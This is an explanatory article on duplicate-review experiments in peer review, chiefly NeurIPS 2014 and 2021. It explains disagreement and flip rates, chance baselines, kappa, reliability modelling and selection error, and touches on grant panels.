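# Consistency experiments on peer review of scientific papers and grants

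## Peer review and the idea of reviewing the same work twice

In peer review, specialists in a field judge research before a journal or conference publishes it or a funder pays for it. Their judgments affect both funding and careers. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, cite an estimate that more than 95% of UK medical research funding is allocated through peer review. In machine learning, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, warn that papers at leading conferences are now used as a proxy for a researcher's quality, and that companies have begun to count them in performance reviews. Yet only a few people read each submission closely, and a different group of equally expert reviewers might have reached a different decision.

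In a consistency experiment, the organisers of a conference or funding programme give identical submissions to two independent groups of reviewers and compare the outcomes. The best-known examples come from NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, whose organisers duplicated about a tenth of the submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that in both years one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. How bad that is depends on how such decisions are made and how often two committees would differ by chance alone.

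### How a conference and a grant panel decide

The main track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs handled them. An area chair is a senior reviewer who runs the discussion of a paper and recommends a decision, and a senior area chair oversees a small group of area chairs. Each paper normally has three or four reviewers. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, collected 76,139 reviews on 19,525 submissions in 2026, or about four each (ICLR, 2026).

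Reviewers first write their reviews separately. Under the current NeurIPS handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), each reviewer rates a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The area chair then writes a short initial assessment so that the authors know which objections matter most. The authors reply in writing, without revising the paper. The reviewers then read the reply and one another's reviews, discuss the paper, and change their scores if they wish. Finally, the area chair writes up a decision and discusses it with the senior area chair, who tries to keep standards consistent across area chairs.

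Chairs decide which papers to accept by judgment, not by applying a formula to the scores. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs often sided with area chairs who argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and they rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair found a serious problem that the reviewers had missed. *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), a NeurIPS notice to area chairs, tells them that their judgment "largely determines our program". The conference accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, or 24.5% of submissions, a rate similar to earlier years. According to the chairs, venue space had a negligible effect, so customary standards mostly set the limit.

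At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, at least three reviewers read each grant application before the panel meets and give it a preliminary score from 1 (exceptional) to 9, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements* from NINDS, the NIH's neurology institute. Panels often use these scores to choose which applications to discuss, and the others receive no final score. At the meeting, the primary reviewer presents the application and leads the discussion. The assigned reviewers may then change their scores, and the other panel members add their own. Staff average the scores, round to one decimal place and multiply by ten. In an example from NIAID, the NIH's infectious-disease institute, an average of 1.34 becomes a score of 13. Many applications also get a percentile, which ranks them against others that the same panel reviewed at its last three meetings.

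Some NIH institutes used to publish a funding line, or payline, which Virginia Tech's *National Institutes of Health Changes to Funding Paylines* (2025) describes as a cutoff above which nearly all proposals got money. That practice ended in January 2026. Two levels of peer review remain, but institute directors make the final choice, and NIH (2026) lists career stage, geographic balance and available funds among the factors they weigh. The director of the NIH's Center for Scientific Review expects no change to the panel process itself, as NIH (2026) reported from an August webinar. The end of paylines matters for anyone who wants to repeat a review, because a second panel's score no longer comes close to being a second funding decision.

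### Why ordinary records are not enough

Conferences and funders already hold many thousands of scores, so the simplest study of consistency would check how far reviewers of the same submission agree. But those reviewers do not stay independent. NeurIPS tells them to read all the other reviews and to revise their own if their evaluation has changed. The 2025 chairs also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, while remaining silent or critical in private. According to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, an applicants' guide archived in 2017, the other members of an NIH panel can see the assigned reviewers' scores before they give their own. Agreement among final scores therefore partly reflects the influence of particular colleagues, who would be different on a second panel.

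Scores given before the discussion avoid this problem, but the decision comes only after the authors' reply, the discussion and the area chair's judgment. These steps might make two committees' decisions more alike, for instance if discussion reliably exposes faulty proofs, or less alike, if one forceful reviewer tends to persuade the rest. Ordinary records cannot show which, because each paper has one discussion, one area chair and one outcome. Following rejected papers to other conferences does not settle it either, since authors revise their work between attempts and the next venue has its own standards.

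Reviewing a paper twice shows what a second committee would have decided. In the 2021 experiment, each copy of a paper had its own committee, made up of reviewers, an area chair and a senior area chair. Neither committee knew that a second copy existed. A difference between the two decisions can therefore come from any stage of the process. Such an experiment cannot detect a prejudice that the whole field shares, because both committees come from the same pool of people and will tend to reach the same verdict.

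### Measuring agreement on decisions

Take an invented conference with 100 papers and two committees, A and B, each of which accepts 20.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **A rejects** | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *disagreement rate* is the share of all submissions on which the committees reach different decisions, here 24 out of 100, or 24%. The *flip rate* is the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejects, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Both figures describe the same 24 papers, so headlines about peer review can sound mild or alarming depending on which one the writer picks. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that an author about to submit would care about the disagreement rate, while someone at the conference looking at an accepted paper would care about the flip rate. An author whose paper was rejected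 by committee A might want to know the chance that B would have accepted it, which is 12 out of 80, or 15%.

The flip rate is the less reliable statistic because it is calculated only from accepted papers, and a selective conference has few of them. Some writers call the flip rate "arbitrariness" and its complement (here 40%) "accept precision", while Cortes and Lawrence use "accept precision" for both quantities in different parts of their paper.

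Neither rate means much without a *chance baseline*, the value to expect if both committees accepted papers at random at the same acceptance rate. With 20% acceptance, both committees would accept a given paper with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would reject it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The remaining 0.32 is the probability of a split decision, so the chance baseline for the disagreement rate is 32%. For the flip rate it is 80%, since a committee choosing at random rejects 80% of the papers the other one accepts. The invented committees did better, at 24% and 60%. Both figures are a quarter below their baselines. The proportions match because, when the two committees accept equally many papers, the flip rate is always the disagreement rate divided by twice the acceptance rate.

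*Kappa* expresses the same comparison as a single number. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the table, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance matters most when committees reject most submissions, because even random decisions would then often agree. Suppose two committees give the same verdict on 75% of papers. If each accepts half of them, random decisions would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.5. If each accepts a quarter, random decisions would produce 62.5% agreement, and kappa falls to 0.33. At 15% acceptance, random decisions would produce 74.5% agreement, almost the same as the committees' 75%. Guthrie and colleagues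 mention two early studies of funding boards that found 73% and 75% agreement on funding decisions and considered it satisfactory. Whether that agreement was satisfactory depends on the share of proposals the boards funded.

ICLR's official acceptance rate for 2026 is 27.4% of all valid submissions, but the rate was 38.9% among papers that stayed in the process long enough to get a decision. The disagreement expected by chance is about 40% at the first rate and about 48% at the second, so a study has to calculate this baseline from the same set of papers in which it counts disagreements.

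Kappa also has a weakness, which is that it averages over acceptances and rejections, and agreement on the two can differ a lot. Cicchetti's review *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1993, first published in 1991) found that when one journal reviewer favoured acceptance, the other agreed 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% for rejection. Some of the gap is arithmetic, because chance agreement is higher on whichever decision is more common, so the gap by itself doesn't show that reviewers are better at recognising bad work than good work. In the invented table, the committees agree on 40% of acceptances and 85% of rejections, but random decisions would have given 20% and 80%, so the improvement over chance is larger for acceptances.

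### Measuring agreement on scores

Accept-or-reject decisions don't distinguish a paper that just missed from a hopeless one, so several other measures use the scores directly. *Single-reviewer reliability* is the correlation between the scores that two independent reviewers give the same submissions. It is 1 if the two reviewers' scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 if they show no such relation. Several of the grant studies that Guthrie and colleagues collected found values near 0.2, though one reported 0.80. *Committee reliability* is the correlation between the average scores of two independent committees. It is normally higher, because the quirks of individual reviewers partly cancel in an average. Committees can therefore agree fairly well even when single-reviewer reliability is low, and comparing one kind of figure with the other is a mistake.

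Correlation does not show whether one reviewer is harsher than another by a constant amount. If one reviewer scores three papers 4, 5 and 6 and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect, even though the first reviewer likes all three papers and the second likes only one.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between submissions. The rest comes from differences between reviewers, either in general harshness or in their opinion of a particular submission. If the scores have a variance of 4 and differences between submissions account for 1, the ICC for a single reviewer is 0.25. Averaging the scores of four independent reviewers shrinks the other 3 units to 0.75, which raises the ICC to 1/1.75, or 0.57. Versions of the ICC differ in whether they treat general harshness as error, and a published figure is hard to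 interpret unless the study states which version it used and for how many reviewers.

Because the ICC is a share of the total variance, it also depends on which submissions are in the sample. Reviewers who easily tell excellent proposals from poor ones may still have a low ICC on a set of proposals that are all excellent. Statisticians call this *range restriction*.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is more like kappa. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so again 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. For the table of 100 papers it is 0.25, the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of reviewers, with missing reviews, and with numerical scores as well as categories. Researchers can also set it to count a gap between scores of 2 and 6 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5.

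### Consistency and correctness

All of these measure *reliability*, the extent to which reviewers agree. *Validity* is the extent to which a score tracks what the organisers want to measure. To illustrate the difference, Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting the references. The committees would make the same decisions, but nobody would consider those decisions correct.

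Low reliability limits how valid reviews can be, but high reliability does not guarantee that they are valid. If two committees reach opposite decisions on a paper, one of them is wrong, unless there is no right decision, as may be the case for a borderline paper. Scores that depend mainly on who happened to read the paper cannot closely track its quality.

Cortes and Lawrence go further and warn against making consistency a goal in itself. Some errors are inevitable, and they would rather those errors vary than always fall on the same type of paper. A paper that uses an unfashionable method has some chance of acceptance if committees differ in their tastes, but none if they all dislike the method. This seems right for authors who can resubmit elsewhere, but it is less comforting for a researcher whose only grant application went to the wrong panel. The argument also has a limit, because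 a lottery would avoid bias against any type of paper but would not select for quality.

To test validity, researchers need to compare review scores with a measure from outside the review process. They most often use citations, which are a rough guide to scientific worth because, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, they do not measure whether industry or government adopted the work.

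## How reviewer disagreement becomes a changed decision

When NeurIPS reviewed 882 papers twice in 2021, the average scores of the two committees had a correlation of 0.586, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In a simple statistical model, this level of disagreement about which papers to accept follows almost directly from the correlation between the scores.

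### What a score consists of

Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, treat each score as a sum of three parts:

score = what reviewers share about the paper + the reviewer's leniency + the rest

The first part of a score is the same for everyone who reviews a given paper. Leniency is the same for every paper a given reviewer scores. The rest is one reviewer's reaction to one paper, which includes differences in expertise and taste as well as mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence call the first part "objective quality", but in the model it is only what reviewers have in common.

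Nobody observes the parts separately, but they affect the scores differently. A large shared part makes all the reviewers of a paper score it high or low together, while a harsh reviewer gives low scores to many papers. Cortes and Lawrence assumed that each part follows a normal distribution and estimated the three variances from about 6,000 scores on the conference's ten-point scale. The estimates were 1.28 for the shared part, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for the rest. Leniency therefore accounts for only about 9% of the total variance, and chairs can estimate and subtract it, as NeurIPS chairs have done since at least 2005.

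With leniency removed, two reviewers' scores vary together only through the shared part. Single-reviewer reliability, written r, is therefore

r = shared variance / (shared variance + variance of the rest)

which here is 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. If the chairs left leniency in, it would count as noise and r would be 0.46.

### From one reviewer to a committee

Averaging the scores of k independent reviewers leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the rest by k. The correlation between the averages of two such committees is the Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

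R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here R is committee reliability. The formula also works backwards, so a correlation between committees gives an estimate for a single reviewer:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the 2021 committee reliability of 0.586 requires the number of reviewers per committee, which Beygelzimer and colleagues do not state directly. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, counted an average of 3.9 reviews per paper in a public collection of that year's reviews. With four reviewers per committee, the formula gives a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.26, and with three, about 0.32. Starting from 0.26, a committee would need 12 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.8 and 26 to reach 0.9.

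Cortes and Lawrence's analysis of the 2014 experiment conflicts with this formula. They estimate a reliability of 0.50 for single reviewers and regard it as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 that they observed between the two committees, even though each committee's score was an average over at least three reviewers. If single reviewers had a reliability of 0.50, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should correlate at 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29, close to the 2021 value. Reviewers apparently agreed more with others on their own committee than with those on the other one, perhaps because they had influenced each other or had more similar backgrounds. The claim that half of a reviewer's score is personal opinion therefore seems to overstate how well the score predicts a separate committee's judgment.

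### From scores to accepted papers

To get from scores to decisions, suppose that each committee accepts every paper whose average score is above a cutoff. Suppose also that the two committees' averages follow a joint normal distribution with correlation R. If each accepts a share *a* of the papers, the cutoff is the point on the normal curve with a share *a* above it. Let *b* be the probability that both averages lie above the cutoff, which standard software calculates from R and *a*. Then

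flip rate = 1 − b/a

disagreement rate = 2(a − b)

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, which puts the cutoff 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.586, *b* is 0.116. Out of 1,000 papers, each committee accepts 227, and both accept 116. Each committee therefore accepts 111 papers that the other rejects, which gives a flip rate of 49% and a disagreement rate of 22%. The actual rates were 50.6% and 23.0%.

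A moderate correlation between two committees' scores, combined with a selective cutoff, is enough to change half of the accepted list, even if no reviewer is careless or biased. Accepted papers score an average of 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, but part of that is luck in the choice of reviewers. A second committee will not repeat the luck, so with a correlation of 0.586, its expected average for the same papers is 0.586 × 1.33, or 0.78. That is barely above the cutoff of 0.75, and about half of the papers end up below it.

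The same calculation supports the lower estimate of reliability for 2014. Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper and a single-reviewer reliability of 0.50. In the simulation, about 63% of accepted papers were accepted again in a second review, a flip rate of 37%, while the real flip rate was about 50%. They correctly note that this gap is within the statistical error of a small experiment, but the correlation they observed, 0.55, gives a flip rate of about 51% at the conference's 23% acceptance rate, which leaves little of the gap to be explained by chance.

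### Why selective conferences look more arbitrary

Keeping the correlation at 0.586 and changing only the acceptance rate gives the following figures.

| Acceptance rate | Disagreement rate | Flip rate | Flip rate by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 35% | 28% | 40% | 65% | 0.39 |
| 22.7% | 22% | 49% | 77% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 12% | 62% | 90% | 0.31 |
| 5% | 7% | 70% | 95% | 0.26 |

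The reviewers are equally good in every row. As the conference becomes more selective, the disagreement rate falls because both committees reject most papers, while the flip rate rises to 70%. Part of that rise comes from the higher chance baseline, but kappa also falls. Very few papers are good enough to clear a high cutoff without luck. At a 5% acceptance rate, the accepted papers average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, but a second committee would be expected to score them at 1.21, well below the cutoff of 1.64.

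Beygelzimer and colleagues saw the flip rate rise in the same way when they applied stricter cutoffs to the 2021 papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) simulates a conference with the size and reviewer noise of ICLR 2027. In the simulation, lowering the acceptance rate from 32% to 28% raised the flip rate from 53% to 57%.

Real scores from a fellowship competition show a similar pattern. Snell (2015), in *Menage a Quoi?*, took 100 applications to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, each with nine independent scores, and randomly drew committees from those scores 10,000 times. With five reviewers and a success rate of 25%, about 5% of the applications won funding almost every time, 45% almost never did, and the outcome for the remaining half depended noticeably on which scores were drawn. With a success rate of 15% or lower, no application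 won funding almost every time. A funder that cuts its success rate should therefore expect more complaints about luck, even if its reviewing is no worse.

### How many of the accepted papers are the wrong ones

The flip rate compares one fallible committee with another. An organiser may care more about *selection error*, the share of accepted submissions that are not in the true top group. The true top group consists of the submissions that would fill the available places if they were ranked by the average judgement of a very large number of independent reviewers.

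Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, show that under the normal model this error depends only on committee reliability and the share selected. It is calculated in the same way as the flip rate, but with R replaced by the square root of R, which is the correlation between a committee's average and the true value. This correlation is higher than R because only one of the two quantities contains noise. For the 2021 figures, this correlation is 0.77 and the selection error is 37%, compared with a flip rate of 49%. Some flips happen because the second committee wrongly rejects a paper that the first one rightly accepted, so a flip rate of one half does not mean that half of the accepted papers were mistakes.

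Bartoš and Martinková call this quantity the false positive rate, a term that more often means the share of undeserving candidates who are selected. They estimated it for several grant programmes from published reliabilities. NIH applications from 2014 to 2016 had a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34 and an average of 2.79 reviewers, and 18% were funded. The estimated selection error was 39.7%, and 8.7% of the unfunded applications belonged in the top group. The same inputs imply a flip rate of about 53%.

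Across the programmes, the selection error ranged from 18% to 75%. The lowest value came from US National Science Foundation proposals, 51% of which won funding. The highest came from an American Institute of Biological Sciences programme that funded as few as 5%. Differences in reliability explain only some of that spread. When Bartoš and Martinková compared the programmes at equal success rates, the largest gap shrank from 58 percentage points to 30. They regard the figures as illustrations because the inputs are averages across fields and years, and because funders also consider things other than scores.

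### What extra reviewers buy

With a single-reviewer reliability of 0.26 and 22.7% acceptance, the model gives these results for committees of different sizes.

| Reviewers per paper | Committee reliability | Flip rate | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 66% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 59% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.59 | 49% | 37% |
| 8 | 0.74 | 39% | 28% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 29% | 21% |

Each doubling of the committee lowers the flip rate by roughly seven to ten percentage points, but it requires adding twice as many reviewers as the previous doubling. Going from four reviewers to eight lowers the flip rate by about 2.6 points per added reviewer, and going from eight to sixteen lowers it by about 1.2. The gain per reviewer shrinks because a second reviewer halves the noise variance in the average, while a ninth reduces it by only a ninth.

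At a large conference, even a small improvement in decisions takes many more reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that raising the number of reviews per paper at ICLR 2027 from 3.1 to 3.9 would have taken about 33,000 more reviews, or about fifty years of working time at three hours each. In their simulation, the extra reviews raised the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top group from 58.5% to 60.8%.

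Advice on the right number of reviewers varies because people have used different standards. Snell recommends five because adding another reviewer brought little further gain in consistency. But he compared a committee's decisions with those of the same committee plus one more member, which shows when an extra reviewer stops changing the outcome. Two separate committees of five could still differ a good deal. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, argued that the precision the NIH required would take far more than the four reviewers then under discussion. Snell cites an estimate as high as 38,416 per application, which is the number the usual sample-size formula gives for estimating an average score to within 0.01 points when single scores have a standard deviation of 1. Sorting good proposals from weaker ones requires much less precision. *What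 works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a review of the evidence, reports an NIH simulation that favoured four reviewers and a study at McGill University that used eleven.

The formula gives no natural point at which to stop adding reviewers. A funder has to decide how much reviewer time a better selection is worth. Near the cutoff, where most of the changed decisions occur, the submissions may differ so little that a better selection is not worth much extra time.

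### What the model leaves out

The model treats reviewers as independent, but discussion brings each committee's final scores closer together. An estimate of r from final scores will therefore be too high, and the predicted flip rate too low. Huang may have run into this problem when he fitted a similar model to final ICLR scores. With four reviewers, his model predicted a correlation of 0.67 between committees, compared with the 0.586 observed at NeurIPS, although some of the difference could be due to using ICLR scores to predict NeurIPS results.

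Reviewers can agree more after discussion and still make worse choices. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who learned nothing new about a paper during discussion but changed their scores as often and as far as real ICLR reviewers with similar first scores and similar distances from their colleagues' scores. In the version based on ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that belonged in the top group fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can also correct misunderstandings, but the public scores do not show how often. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between committees rose only slightly, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after.

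Real scores are also whole numbers on a short scale, while the model's are continuous. Visscher and Yengo (2023), in *The effect of the scale of grant scoring on ranking accuracy*, found that this loses little information. A five-point scale correlates at 0.958 with a continuous one, and a ten-point scale at 0.987. They conclude that funders would do better to add assessors than to refine the scale. But their calculation assumes the best possible boundaries between scores and measures accuracy over the whole range of proposals. A conference needs accuracy at the cutoff, where coarse scores produce ties. In the simulated ICLR 2027, which had four score levels and mostly three reviews per paper, 21% of the papers had an average score exactly at the cutoff. Even error-free reviewers would have identified only 77.5% of the top group on that scale, because ties at the cutoff had to be broken at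 random.

A fixed cutoff also ignores the judgement of area chairs, who would read the tied papers' reviews instead of drawing lots. Chairs may add noise or catch errors that don't show in the scores. Huang tested the first possibility by replacing the cutoff with a probability of acceptance that rose with the score, which raised the predicted disagreement rate for four reviewers from 21.9% to 25.7%. He treats the increase as an upper limit on what chairs' noise contributes, since a second chair would also recognise the reasons for some departures from the scores.

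The model's most serious omission is error that all reviewers share, because it treats that error as quality. Bartoš and Martinková therefore describe their estimate of selection error as a lower bound. When they reversed the ratings of a tenth of the applicants in one test, the method overestimated how many of the best applicants the procedure had selected.

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers' shared opinion correlates at 0.7 with what the conference wants to select. By a rough calculation, the selection error would then rise from 37% to about 52% at the 2021 reliability and acceptance rate. With unlimited reviewers, any two committees would agree on every paper, so the flip rate would fall to zero, but about 41% of the accepted papers would still be the wrong ones.

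## The NeurIPS 2014 experiment

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence were the programme chairs of the 2014 conference, then called NIPS. They had 1,678 submissions, 1,474 reviewers and 92 area chairs, and they wanted to know what would happen if they ran the review process again. Repeating it for every paper would have doubled the work, so they picked 170 papers at random, about a tenth of the total, and had two committees review each one.

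To keep the committees apart, the program chairs divided the reviewers and area chairs into two halves. A script assigned the reviewers at random, while the program chairs split the area chairs so that both halves had the same range of expertise (Lawrence, 2014, *Managing Microsoft's Conference Management Toolkit with Python for NIPS 2014*). According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, the program chairs then recorded one half as having a conflict of interest with the original papers and the other half with the copies.

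Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10. A 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold and a 5 marginally below it. A 10 was meant for a paper whose rejection would make the reviewer consider never reviewing for the conference again. After the authors' replies and two weeks of discussion, area chairs settled the decisions in a week of teleconferences.

The conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee did. It accepted 65 of the 170 duplicated papers, or 38%, compared with 23% of the others.

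One weakness of the design was that area chairs, unlike reviewers, knew which papers had a second copy. In his talk *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, Lawrence says that the program chairs asked for no special treatment of these papers, but he cannot rule out that area chairs were slightly kinder to them.

Before reviewing began, Cortes forecast that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers and Lawrence forecast 20%, as Lawrence reported in *the nips experiment* (2014). The prediction market SciCast took public forecasts in the week before the results. *Can you predict the degree of consistency of NIPS reviewers* (2014) told participants that only two people had seen both sets of decisions. At an acceptance rate of 23%, a disagreement rate of 25% means a flip rate of 54%, and 20% means 43%. The chairs therefore expected roughly the result they got, although disagreement on 20%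 or 25% of papers does not sound like a change to half of the programme.

### What the two committees decided

Four of the 170 papers were either withdrawn or rejected without a full review. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2024) gives these decisions for the other 166.

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 | 44 |
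| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| **Total** | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, the figure the chairs announced at the conference. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) give 25.0%, which does not match the counts. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that committee 1 accepted, and committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that committee 2 accepted, so the flip rate was 49.4%. A paper that one committee rejected had a 17.5% chance of being accepted by the other.

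If both committees had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 38.7% of the submissions, and the flip rate would have been 74%. They would have agreed to accept about 11 papers, half as many as the real committees did. The real committees' kappa is 0.33. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate a slightly lower baseline of 37.5% because they round the acceptance rate to 25%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than either baseline.

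Only 65 papers were accepted by at least one committee, so the flip rate is quite uncertain. To estimate the uncertainty, Lawrence counted the papers with each of three outcomes (two acceptances, a split, two rejections). He first assumed that every combination of probabilities for these outcomes was equally likely, then updated that assumption with the counts. He concluded in *NIPS Experiment Analysis* (2015) that a rerun would accept between 38% and 64% of the same papers, which means a second committee could have replaced anywhere from a bit more than a third of the programme to well over half of it. Random selection would repeat only about a quarter of the papers, so the experiment does show that the committees did better than chance.

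### A quarter of the decisions or half of the programme

The announcement of the 25.9% figure drew less attention than a guest blog post by Eric Price, a theoretical computer scientist who had attended the conference. Lawrence's list of reactions, *Blogs on the NIPS Experiment* (2015), says that Price's post seemed to do the most to publicise the experiment. Price argued that most people he had talked to had misunderstood the figure. He did not have the full table, but he knew that the committees had disagreed on 43 papers and that each had a target acceptance rate of 22.5%, or 37 to 38 papers. He calculated that about 57% of the papers accepted by one committee must have been rejected by the other, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 75%. Random decisions would have given 77.5%. The people he spoke to had generally expected about 30%, which at that acceptance rate would have required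 the committees to disagree on fewer than 14% of submissions.

Price calculated correctly from the target acceptance rate, but the committees actually accepted 26% of the duplicated papers. The same 43 disagreements were therefore spread over more acceptances, and the flip rate was about 49%. Price's conclusion that *most* accepted papers would fail a second review was slightly overstated. Lawrence found that sampling error could easily explain the higher acceptance rate, though area chairs may also have been lenient.

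John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, called the flip rate "arbitrariness" in *Communications of the ACM*. He put it at about 60% and stressed that this was much closer to the 78% of a random process than to zero. The corrected rate of 49% is also closer to its baseline of 74% than to zero, but by a smaller margin.

Langford argued that a high value does not show that the process is unfair, because a lottery is very arbitrary but also fair in one sense. He added that a conference should not aim for zero, because even a meaningless rule, such as accepting papers by the last digits of a code computed from each file, would achieve that. He advised new authors not to be so discouraged by a rejection.

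Boaz Barak, who had chaired a major theory conference, was less troubled. In *Quick comments on the NIPS experiment* (2014), he argued that a committee's job is to put together a varied and stimulating programme, and that different committees will naturally do this differently because papers have different strengths that appeal to different people. He would have taken perfect agreement as a sign of groupthink. He also noted that the result was not much worse than the chairs had predicted.

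A reply under Barak's post, apparently from one of the organisers, gives some evidence for this view. The organisers had looked through the papers with conflicting decisions, mainly to check whether the rejecting committee had found a fatal flaw that the accepting one had missed. They found no such case, and the differences in scores seemed to come from subjective opinion. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but both committees could still have overlooked the same flaws.

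Of the two headline numbers, Price and Langford's seems to measure what most readers of a conference programme care about, since acceptances appear on CVs. But "half" is as easy to misread as "a quarter", because many readers will compare it with zero when they should compare it with the 74% that random selection would give.

### Can the table show where the randomness lies?

Price suggested a rough model in which half of the submissions are poor and reliably rejected, and the rest are accepted or rejected by a fair coin flip. The model fits the actual results better than it fits the figures he had. For 166 papers, it predicts about 21 double acceptances, 42 splits and 104 double rejections, compared with the actual 22, 43 and 101. He also showed that his figures were compatible with the reverse, in which 7% of papers are certain to be accepted and the rest are decided at random.

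François (2015) formalised the coin-flip idea in *Arbitrariness of peer review*. In his model, a share *x* of submissions meets basic standards such as correctness and novelty, and a committee accepts each of those with probability *y*. The acceptance rate is then *xy* and the flip rate is 1 − *y*. From the publicly discussed acceptance rate of 22.5% and flip rate of 60%, he estimated *x* at 56%, with a 95% interval from 34% to 83%. He recommended raising the acceptance rate towards 56%, which in his model would bring arbitrariness close to zero.

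The recommendation assumes that any two committees would agree perfectly on which papers meet the basic standards, which the data cannot confirm. The table is fitted just as well by a model in which quality varies continuously and the two committees' average scores have a correlation of 0.55, as they did in 2014. This model predicts about 23 double acceptances and 42 splits, but it also predicts that the flip rate would still be about 28% if the conference accepted 56% of submissions. Accepting more papers would lower the flip rate under both models, but would bring it close to zero only under François's.

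Price also described a continuous model, which he credited to Jacob Abernethy, an area chair. In this model, each paper has a true score, and each reviewer's score differs from it by some random amount. Price added that a conference could use this model without duplicate reviews, because it could estimate the noise from its existing scores. Researchers can test that suggestion with the 2014 data, since Cortes and Lawrence had fitted a model of this kind to the ordinary scores.

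### The calibration model

The chairs originally used their three-part model of a score to correct for harsh and generous reviewers. In *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014), Lawrence writes that John Platt first corrected scores this way in 2002. A reviewer in 2014 typically had only about four papers, too few to measure their leniency precisely. The model therefore assumes that leniency follows a normal distribution across reviewers, which pulls each reviewer's estimated leniency towards the average.

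Area chairs saw the corrected scores next to the original ones. The chairs also calculated a probability of acceptance for each paper by drawing 1,000 plausible sets of corrected scores, ranking the papers in each set and counting how often each paper was near the top. The draws varied only the estimates of reviewers' leniency and kept their opinions of the paper fixed. Because differences in those opinions are the main source of disagreement between committees, the probability is not the chance that a second committee would accept the paper.

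With leniency removed, the fitted variances are 1.28 for the shared part and 1.27 for the individual reaction, so Cortes and Lawrence concluded that a review score is about half subjective. Lawrence repeated the claim in 2024 and said the duplicate experiment supports it "with roughly 50% correlation".

### How much of a score is opinion

The two numbers agree by coincidence. The model's 0.50 is the correlation between single reviewers, which implies a correlation of 0.75 between the averages of three-reviewer committees. In the experiment, the correlation between averages was only 0.54 for the original scores and 0.55 for the corrected ones.

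Cortes and Lawrence's simulation, in which two committees had about 63% of their accepted papers in common, starts from the same 0.50. There are too few real decisions to rule the simulation out, because 63% is just inside Lawrence's range of 38% to 64%. The scores do rule it out, because the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.55 for 166 papers runs from about 0.43 to 0.65, well below 0.75.

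The chairs fitted the model and calculated the correlation from the same set of scores. In their code, both calculations use a file of reviews dated 6 September 2014, after the discussions and teleconferences and three days before authors learned the decisions. The fitted variances therefore describe scores that reviewers had already had time to adjust in response to one another's.

Small adjustments to reviewers' scores would have been enough to produce the gap. Suppose that reviewers' first scores were independent and had a single-reviewer reliability of 0.29, the value that fits a correlation of 0.55 between three-reviewer committees. If each reviewer then moved their score a quarter of the way towards their own committee's average, the averages would not change, and neither would the correlation between committees. But the scores within each committee would be closer together, and a model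 fitted to them would give a single-reviewer reliability of 0.50.

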